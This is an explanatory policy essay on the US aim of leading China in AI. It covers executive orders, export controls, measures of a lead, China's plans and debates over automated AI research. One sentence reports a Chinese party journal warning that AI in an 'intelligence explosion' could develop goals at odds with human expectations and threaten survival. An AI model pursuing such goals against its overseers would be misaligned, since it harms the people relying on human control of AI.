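# Should the United States Aim to Grow AI Faster Than China? The Objective and Its Measures

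## How leading China in AI became an aim of US policy

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and since 2025 the US government has described its work on AI as a race that it intends to win. Leading in AI was already an aim in February 2019, when President Donald Trump signed an order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." After 2024, officials began to speak of dominance rather than leadership, and they used that goal to justify many more decisions, from faster permits for data centers to legal challenges against state AI laws. Some people now want to make growing AI faster than China an explicit national objective, with measures to track it.

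### Chips, power and models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, a process that can take months. Compute is the computing power available for training models and for the further calculation needed to produce each answer. It comes from specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. Data centers hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, which use a great deal of electricity. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run roughly half a million of the chips that Nvidia was selling in 2025. A shortage of either chips or electricity limits how much of the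 other a country can use for AI. The quality of a model also depends on data, skilled researchers and training methods. Because a better method can get the same result from fewer chips, a country can be far behind in compute but much closer in the quality of its models.

Export controls are rules that require a company to get a license before selling advanced chips or chipmaking tools to China. The Commerce Department introduced the main set in October 2022, under President Joe Biden, and tightened it over the next two years. Those rules covered hardware but generally left Chinese companies free to rent the use of such chips in data centers abroad. They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is how they bind TSMC. The controls apply where China is weakest, because Chinese companies can build data centers and power plants quickly but can't yet make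 the best chips in large numbers. The Trump administration has kept most of the controls while allowing some sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

### From a warning to a race, 2024 and 2025

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which instructed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster. He warned in it that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the same point in a speech that day: America had a lead, nothing guaranteed it, and slow deployment could squander it. Their worry was mostly about how quickly the government would put AI to use. Biden also kept a set of safety requirements alongside the competitive aim, chiefly an executive order of October 2023 under which developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests. (An executive order is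 a president's instruction to federal agencies. It isn't a law passed by Congress, and the next president can cancel it.)

Trump cancelled the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant. The order's operative parts dealt with removing Biden's rules and planning what would come next. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to send him "an action plan to achieve the policy" (text as reprinted by the trade-law website CustomsMobile).

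The result was *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025 and which remains the fullest statement of the aim. On the accompanying website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and explains why it wants to win: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and will also gain broad economic and security benefits. A good deal of later policy assumes that size leads to influence over standards, and that both lead to these benefits. The plan does not define "ecosystem", which could mean the chips, the data centers, the models, the companies and their customers, or all of these together.

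The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. The first opens with a goal about the quality of AI systems: "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, as held in the policy database AGORA). The same sentence adds that the country must also lead in creative and transformative uses of those systems. The plan therefore set at least two goals from the start, and a country could achieve one without the other.

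According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House in 2025 saw a race "primarily with China" and believed that a hands-off policy toward companies would best secure an American victory. That reading fits orders Trump signed on July 23, the day the plan was released. One sped up federal permits for data centers. Another promoted exports of the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centers, models and applications on which AI services rest. Selling the stack abroad follows directly from the claim about standards, since foreign customers make an ecosystem larger.

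The race language then appeared in orders on other subjects. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to scientific research using the Department of Energy's national laboratories. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI development.

Trump's next order, on December 11, 2025, used the same aim against the states. Several had passed their own AI laws, and Trump argued that having to comply with dozens of different rulebooks would hold companies back in the race. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) declared that American leadership in AI "will promote United States national and economic security and dominance across many domains." It repeated the policy of sustaining and enhancing AI dominance,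 now through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The race was now the reason for displacing rules that state legislatures had written for other purposes, such as consumer protection.

### Security, a new name and a new task force, 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration was presenting its record as a list of firsts. In May the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, the White House said the agreements established the US military as "the premier AI-enabled fighting force", but it offered no comparison with China's military to support the phrase.

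By contrast, most of the White House's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with cyberattacks, although Trump began by again crediting industry and his own refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging route of attack. The order gave agencies 30 days to prioritize defending federal computer systems. It also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

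The Arms Control Association reads the June order as a turn toward caution after the earlier directives. The turn is limited, because participation is voluntary and the United States still aims to be first. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order lists three purposes: strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure, and ensuring that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation". In the order itself, Trump described an effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", implying that the two rise together. The order does not name China and mentions only "adversaries" who steal American intellectual property.

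On September 29 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. Until Congress adopts one, the term means whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is broad enough to include spam filters. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" differently,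 to mean AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and the government does not claim in its documents that such a system exists.

On the same day, six technology executives joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers: company controls that monitor what frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026),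 in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies that signed already followed several of the practices.

Even at a safety event, participants talked about winning. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Amodei telling reporters, "If we work with the President and everyone here, we can win safely." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described a consensus in the room that American leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security."

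Five days later, on October 4, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Three other officials lead it with him: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

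Trump announced the Force's mandate in a social media post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", to protect the interests of all Americans and to improve their lives. It is also to handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trump's post did not task the Force with measuring the US position against China, though it would be the natural body to do so if the government adopted an official measure.

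### No official measure of being ahead

None of these documents sets a numerical threshold for being ahead of China, a date for reaching it, or an official way to measure it. Their many deadlines all apply to paperwork and programs, such as 180 days for a plan and 60 days for a definition. White House advisers have named world market share as their test of winning, but they did so in public remarks, not in any of the orders.

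The wording closest to a growth objective is in the Action Plan, where the White House wrote that the country "needs to innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". That sentence compares speeds. The other statements of the aim compare positions, variously the largest ecosystem, the most powerful systems, or continued leadership. The government's newer website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, repeats the claim about standards but refers to whoever "builds" the largest ecosystem, where the earlier version had "has". The line "We intend to win it" appears above that claim, without a definition of winning.

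The June 2026 order comes close to creating an official measure of AI, but for a different purpose. Trump instructed several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The threshold is a fixed standard for judging how dangerous a model may be, so an American model can meet it however far behind the best Chinese model is.

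### China's stated aims

Chinese planners have set more numerical targets than their American counterparts. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion). In August 2025 the State Council added the AI Plus initiative to spread AI through industry, science, consumer services, government and daily life. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 2017 plan's goal of becoming the world's main center is relative, much like the American aim, since only one country can achieve it. But the figures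 in both plans measure China's own output and use of AI, so China could meet all of them without overtaking the United States.

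## What "growing AI faster than China" can mean

Taken literally, "growing AI faster than China" compares two growth rates, but people who use the phrase often mean that the American lead should get larger or last longer. The distinction matters because AI is growing very fast from unequal starting points, so the United States can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another in the same year. It would hardly matter for two slow-growing countries of about the same size.

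### Four readings

Take anything that both countries have and that analysts can count, such as compute. Call the American level U and the Chinese level C, and call their annual growth rates u and g, so that 70% growth means u = 0.7. The objective could then be any of these:

- a higher growth rate: u is greater than g;
- a larger absolute gap: U − C increases;
- a higher ratio: U/C increases;
- a longer catch-up time: China would need more years than before to reach the level that the United States has now.

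The catch-up time needs a short derivation. After t years of growth, China's level is C × (1+g)^t. China reaches today's American level when that equals U, and solving for t gives:

t = ln(U/C) / ln(1+g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds only if China keeps growing at the same rate, and it gives the time China would take to reach the United States' current level, not the level the United States will have reached by then.

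Suppose the United States starts with 7 units and China with 1. Over the next year, the American level grows by 70% to 11.9 and the Chinese level grows by 100% to 2. These growth rates are invented for illustration.

| Reading | At the start | A year later | Did the US meet the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | – | 70%, against China's 100% | No |
| Absolute gap | 6 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Ratio | 7 | 5.95 | No |
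| Catch-up time | 2.8 years | 2.6 years | No |

The year is a success on one of the four readings, because the gap grew by 65%, and a failure on the other three. A president who had promised a bigger lead could therefore claim success, and his critics could use any of the other readings to dispute it.

The gap is the easiest of these measures for a country that is far ahead to increase. At 7 to 1, it widens if American growth is more than a seventh of Chinese growth, so American growth of 15% would have been enough. If both countries kept up the growth rates in the illustration, the gap would widen for ten years and then collapse, and China would draw level just before the end of the twelfth year. For almost all of that time, the United States would also have "the largest AI ecosystem", the phrase from the White House's AI strategy. The gap is meaningful, since ten extra units of compute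 can do ten units of extra work, but it gives very little warning that a lead is about to disappear.

Comparing growth rates always gives the same answer as checking the change in the ratio, because next year's ratio is this year's multiplied by (1+u)/(1+g). Only the gap and the catch-up time can give a different answer.

Koenig's *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag* (1992) works through the same puzzle with a developed country, A, and a less developed country, B. A's technology doubles in capability every five years, and B's every three and a third. Between 1970 and 1990, B goes from 20 years behind A to 10 years behind, while the difference in capability grows from 15 units to 192. Koenig suggests using "gap" for the difference in units and "lag" for the difference in years. He adds that the paradox becomes more pronounced the faster the technology grows. AI's doubling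 times are shorter than the ones he was writing about.

*A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl 1987) showed that a lag can be measured in two directions. The backward lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In the paper's example, men's real wages had reached women's 1976 level by 1969, so women were seven years behind. The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is the catch-up time above. The backward lag depends on the leader's growth rate, and the forward lag depends on the follower's. In the illustration, China's initial backward lag is 3.7 years (if the United States had been growing at 70% all along) and its forward lag is 2.8 years. Estimates of the lead time of frontier models usually measure the backward lag, since they count how long Chinese developers took to match a level that an American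 model had already reached.

Sicherl also showed that a given ratio between two countries represents a shorter lead in time when growth is faster. A sevenfold advantage is a lead of about 20 years over a rival growing at 10% a year, but less than three years over a rival that doubles every year. This is why the United States can have both a huge advantage in chips and a short lead in models.

The weakness of the forward version is that it depends on a forecast. Suppose that at the end of the illustrated year, with the ratio down to 5.95, analysts forecast that Chinese growth will slow from 100% to 60%. The catch-up time then rises to 3.8 years, and the United States appears to have lengthened its lead in a year when it lost ground. The analysts may be right, but anyone who reports a longer catch-up time should say how much of the change comes from what happened and how much from the new forecast.

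### Getting ahead by slowing the rival

All four readings are relative objectives, which define success by how a country compares with a rival. Absolute objectives, such as China's targets for the spread of AI agents and smart devices, set a result to reach regardless of what the rival does.

A country can meet a relative objective by holding its rival back. Suppose the United States and China again start at 7 and 1, and the United States adopts restrictions that cut Chinese growth from 100% to 30% but also cost American companies enough sales to cut their own growth from 70% to 40%. A year later the levels are 9.8 and 1.3. American growth is higher than Chinese growth, the gap has risen to 8.5, the ratio has risen to 7.5, and the catch-up time has risen from 2.8 years to 7.7. The United States has met the objective on every reading, but it has 9.8 units of AI instead of the 11.9 it would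 have had without the restrictions.

The value of that trade depends on why the United States wants the lead. If the purpose is military, a weaker rival may be worth more than the lost 2.1 units, but slowing China does not directly serve goals such as cheaper medicine or higher wages.

American policy has deliberately included slowing China since at least 2022. In a speech that September, a few weeks before the main export controls, Biden's national security adviser said such controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. His example was Russia, which he said had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

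Slowing a rival can also change how fast it grows later. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that the controls had made it harder for Chinese AI developers to get large amounts of compute, but had also pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips. According to his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan thinks the controls may speed up China's chip development over the medium and long term. In the formula, the controls lower g now and may raise it later, so a catch-up time calculated from this year's g could be too long.

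### As large a lead as possible, or a large enough one

In his 2022 speech, Sullivan also described a change in how large a lead Washington wanted. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said this was no longer enough and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

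The older policy sets a target margin. Once the United States has that margin, it can spend its effort on other things and sell China whatever doesn't threaten the lead. Under the newer policy, no lead is big enough, and any sale that helps China counts as a loss. The two policies can therefore lead to opposite decisions even when they use the same measure.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under Biden, described the thinking as letting China have "good enough" computing power while American companies earned the revenue and the United States kept its lead. The goal under this reasoning is to keep a lead rather than maximize it, since someone who wanted the largest possible lead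 would have refused the sale. Kahl saw a danger that selling the chips would help Chinese companies gain ground in spreading cheaper AI around the world and in building it into machines and factories.

How large a lead the United States needs depends on what the lead is for. A military planner might want enough months to repair software flaws before a rival has a model that can exploit them, while an exporter might want to stay far enough ahead that foreign customers keep buying. These goals call for leads of different sizes, and possibly for different ways of measuring them. The White House's term "dominance" could describe either goal.

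### What is supposed to grow

The formulas work for anything countable, but "AI" could mean the models, the compute, the use of AI in the economy or its use by the military. Compute fits the formulas best because it has natural units. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes making compute the principal unit of US–China technological competition. But it warns that the national total doesn't show whether China can bring enough compute together in one place, which the paper considers the decisive question. A country with less compute overall could still concentrate enough to train a first-rate model.

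Growth is harder to measure for models. Researchers compare models by their test scores, and a model that gets 80% of the questions right isn't twice as capable as one that gets 40%. Scores also stop at 100%, so the leader's growth on a test must eventually fall to zero. Gaps, ratios and growth rates therefore mean little for test scores, which is why analysts usually state a lead in months.

Economic use also has a ceiling if the measure is the share of firms using AI. A country where 80% of firms use it cannot double that share, while a country at 20% can, so the country that is behind will often show faster growth just because it started lower. Revenue has no ceiling, but it undercounts models that people can download for free. There is hardly any data on military use to put into the formulas, since the armed forces keep much of it secret. Even a count of the systems they had bought would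 be a poor measure of whether those systems worked in a war.

A country can gain on one of these four without gaining on the others. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Kahl and Mitre describe five races between the United States and China. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to integrate it into the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. They thought the United States had a narrow lead in the first race and was in a far more precarious position in the rest.

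In his Foreign Affairs article, Kahl writes that the Trump administration treats AI as "a contest with a single finish line and a single victor", like the space race. He argues that the competition is instead splitting into several domains: the most advanced models; data centers and chips; influence over which technologies and standards the world uses; and AI in physical systems such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. American companies lead in frontier models, but Kahl already found their lead over the best Chinese models marginal for routine jobs like translation or customer service. The biggest American advantage is in compute, where he puts the American share at about 70% and the Chinese share at about 10% (the 7 to 1 ratio in the illustration). China is stronger in spreading cheap models and in putting AI into factories. Kahl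 therefore expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with each country ahead in different parts of the field and neither winning outright.

The argument depends on the domains staying separate. If very capable models could quickly design better robots, run factories and do AI research, a lead in models would become a lead in every domain, and there would be only one race. Späth (2026) takes something like this view in *The Great AI Game*, written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs. He argues that most states don't need to race to the frontier because they can get good enough systems from others, but that for the United States and China the race is "genuinely first-past-the-post". Yet he lists superior models, compute and talent as the decisive advantages, and a country can lead in one of those without leading in the others. So far the evidence fits Kahl better, since a large American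 lead in compute has not produced an equally large lead in cheap models or industrial robots. That could change if AI comes to do most of the work of turning a lead in one domain into a lead in another.

### Whether China is running the same race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. Many people in Washington treat it as the end point of the AI race, on the theory that such a system could improve itself and outpace every rival. "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," Chan told the House committee. He said Beijing wants a powerful general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, science and government. He described China as a whole as "running several different AI races" to get more out of limited compute, get people to use AI, and build it into physical products. He said the United States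 would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered.

Chan had given his reasons two months earlier in a newsletter, *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once, and the AI Plus initiative does not refer to it directly. The Chinese term for AGI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can also mean "general-purpose AI". He suggested that Chinese officials are unsure whether today's methods lead to AGI, and expect China to catch up quickly even if the United States reaches AGI first.

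He also said that if Beijing were secretly sprinting, it would probably import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take control of private companies' data centers to pool their compute, and stop Chinese developers from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these happening. This is the most useful part of his case because it doesn't depend on how slogans are translated.

The translation is disputed. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, calls AGI a critical objective of Chinese state planning, citing the same phrase from the 2017 plan that Chan treats as a passing mention. In March 2026, China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes a promise to explore paths toward AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national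 policy document, but reads "explore" as a sign of caution. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the wording makes the "general-purpose AI" translation hard to sustain, because the planners list AGI separately from general-purpose models. She still concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

Some Chinese companies, however, do say they are aiming for AGI. As Chan himself reported, DeepSeek's founder has called AGI the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of going past it to AI that surpasses people and improves itself. Qian argues that official language is a poor guide to what such companies are building. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American labs would describe that as a step toward self-improving AI, but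 MiniMax did not use the term. Chinese companies can do much of what a race to AGI would require even if the government never announces one.

One of Chan's warning signs has also begun to appear. In July 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would cover running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model over the internet. Beijing may simply want to stop theft and misuse. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) pointed out in August that Xi Jinping had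 called for both openness and control in the same speech, and judged that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The post adds that the article doesn't call for slowing down. Someone writing in the party's leading journal therefore takes self-improving AI seriously, though more as a danger than a prize.

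Chan's description of Beijing's priorities still looks right as of late 2026, but Beijing chose those priorities under constraints and could change them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deployment partly to its shortage of chips, which would eventually end if Chinese chipmakers succeed. In the illustration, a decision in Beijing that raised Chinese growth from 100% to 200% a year would cut the catch-up time from 2.8 years to 1.8 before either country had added any chips.

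## The argument for making it a national objective

Senators, government advisers and AI companies have each published parts of a proposal for the government to grow AI faster than China and to judge success by data center capacity and the lead time of American models. No prominent proposal explicitly combines all of these parts, but one company has named the lead it thinks the country should have.

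### The nearest proposals

In November 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a nonbinding resolution on AI. According to the Office of Senator Coons (2025), they want American companies to build the world's most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of AI models on American soil, and they see China's efforts to close the gap as a threat held back mainly by its lack of compute. In the text Coons's office released, American primacy in AI is "a national imperative". The resolution comes close to naming both measures, since supercomputers are compute and next-generation models are the frontier. But the goal for each is only to be first, and even a very small lead would meet it.

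The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed more ambitious means in November 2024, when it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The title of The Decoder's article, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, gives the purpose as outpacing China but attributes the commission's recommendation to Congress itself.

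The best-known target for data center capacity comes from industry. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) sets a target of at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for the American AI sector by 2028. Anthropic based it on what training and running the models would require, so the United States could meet it while falling behind China. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) instead compared the two countries, warning of an "Electron Gap" because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total U.S. capacity. That figure covers electricity for all purposes, of which data centers use a small part.

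Congress has funded an estimate of America's AI lead over China but has not made that lead a national objective. Its 2026 budget gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, $10 million to evaluate China's frontier models and estimate the gap between American and Chinese progress, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). If a president adopted the objective, that estimate could become the official measure.

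### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The fullest case for a lead of a particular size is *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in May 2026. Anthropic expects AI with transformative effects to exist by 2028 and describes two ways the competition could stand by then.

In the favorable scenario it describes, Washington has cut off Chinese developers' access to smuggled chips and overseas data centers. It has also curbed distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't reach the American capabilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese companies find customers only in a few autocracies.

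In the other scenario, Washington leaves those routes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has adopted AI faster than the United States has, in both the economy and the military. Huawei and Alibaba data centers offer cheap, good-enough AI across poorer countries, and Chinese military hackers have gotten further into American infrastructure.

Anthropic therefore recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. It wants "democracies," not only the United States, to lead in domestic use and worldwide distribution of AI as well as in the models. It does not promise a final victory because, it says, the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

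Anthropic put the American lead in May at "at least several months", and its bad scenario for 2028 has China a few months behind, which is about the same gap. That scenario is bad mostly because of how well China uses its models and how widely it sells them. So the paper gives reason to think that today's lead is too short to protect the United States, but much less reason to think that losing a little of it would be a disaster. Anthropic also gives no calculation behind the figure of 12 to 24 months, which would mean at least doubling the present lead in under two years.

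Anthropic has a commercial interest in its recommendations. Chinese developers compete with it for customers, and each recommendation would either hold those competitors back or help Anthropic sell abroad. That doesn't make its analysis wrong, and because the company depends on compute, it has good information about how a shortage affects a developer. But the parts of the analysis that others can check deserve more weight. The Decoder covered the pitch under the title *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the ChinAI newsletter, is harsher. It compares the company's papers to religious dogma and accuses Anthropic of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Rhodium Group uses the word "hubris" for the wider belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage,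 and Anthropic uses the same verb for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### Five premises

Put together, the case for the objective runs as follows:

1. AI capability becomes economic and military power.
2. Much of that power depends on a country's position relative to its rivals.
3. Chinese leadership would be worse for the United States and its allies than American leadership.
4. US policy can change how fast the two countries move relative to each other.
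5. One explicit objective coordinates agencies and companies better than many separate aims.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a lead is worth having, and premise 4 implies that the United States can pursue one. Someone could accept all four and still see no need for a declared national objective, so the argument also needs premise 5.

### From capability to power

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, believes that whoever wins the AI race will have the strongest military and economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost*. American Global Strategies explains the reasoning behind such statements more fully in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. The firm, which Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded, advises businesses on government policy. Its former officials argue that AI differs from earlier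 military breakthroughs because it improves almost everything at once. A commander has a decisive advantage if their software combines data from satellites, sensors and public sources faster than the enemy's. AI makes expensive missiles more accurate and lets cheap drones operate in large numbers. In factories it predicts breakdowns and checks quality, which could make it profitable to bring production back from low-wage countries.

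A good model benefits a country only when people use it, and many analysts think adoption is the true source of power. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* applies the point to the military. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but the money to carry it out did not follow. China's government can direct its technology companies to work for the military at once, whereas the Pentagon has to wait for Congress. On this view, the United States can lose a three-month lead in models in the time Congress takes to pass a budget.

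Anthropic replies that the delay is shrinking, and that a government could deploy a new capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drones "in weeks, not years". It has some evidence for software. In April it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The claim is harder to support for drones, because people have to manufacture them and learn to use them, and a better model speeds up only part of that work.

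### Whether a lead of months decides anything

The main doubt about relative position is whether a short lead would matter. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses an estimate by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that China was perhaps three to six months behind. If the two countries reach AGI six months apart, Froman asks, what will happen in those six months to put the winner in a completely different position? He adds that nobody may be able to tell when AGI has arrived, and he suspects that the United States is pursuing the wrong goal while China concentrates on industry.

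The doubt is reasonable for most of the economy. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic model in June instead of December gains six months of better diagnoses, but it doesn't prevent other hospitals from getting one later. Supporters of the objective have to find capabilities for which arriving first changes what happens afterward.

They usually begin with the speed of progress. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* has AI's software capabilities doubling every seven months and its cyber capabilities every five. Analysts usually express such doublings as the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. If a capability doubles every d months, a country that is L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times as much of it. At those rates, a lead would be worth:

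| Lead | Software tasks | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 27.9 times |

The difference in the length of tasks that models can handle explains why Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years. With a six-month lead, the two countries would have broadly similar tools. With a 24-month lead, the leader's best cyber model could handle tasks that take more than a day, while the follower's could handle tasks of about an hour. However, a model that can handle a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

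Cyberattacks are the clearest case in which a lead of months matters. If an American model can find a certain class of software flaw in March and a Chinese model can't until September, software companies have six months to repair those flaws before China can find them the same way. Once a company repairs a flaw and users install the repair, the flaw is gone for good. If the Chinese model came first, China's hackers would have those six months to exploit the flaws. The benefit depends on users installing the repairs, however, and many power companies and hospitals run old software for years. The United States would also have to be first again with every new model to keep the benefit. The bank JPMorganChase expects the competitive position to shift again once China develops comparable technology.

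Automated AI research is a less certain case with higher stakes. If models do much of the work of designing their successors, progress will speed up first in the country that gets there first. If automation made research four times as fast, and American developers achieved it six months before Chinese ones, they would make as much progress in those six months as would previously have taken two years. Chinese developers would then reach the same level of automation and speed up too.

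If Chinese developers automate AI research in the same way and at the same pace, they stay six months behind, even though the gap in capability becomes much larger. To lengthen their lead, American developers need an advantage that Chinese developers can't gain just by waiting. Anthropic thinks compute is that advantage, because automated researchers still need chips to run experiments, and a developer with more chips will find more improvements. Distillation and theft help the follower catch up by letting it skip steps. A short lead in automated research could therefore be decisive, but only if combined with the large American advantage in chips.

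Automation also divides the people who would run the race. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to develop ways to "pace" automated research through international coordination. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee that America could win the commercial race but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall 2025). He favored a narrow dialogue with Beijing that might lead to a treaty. He would accept the objective of outgrowing China in ordinary AI but reject it for the most powerful systems.

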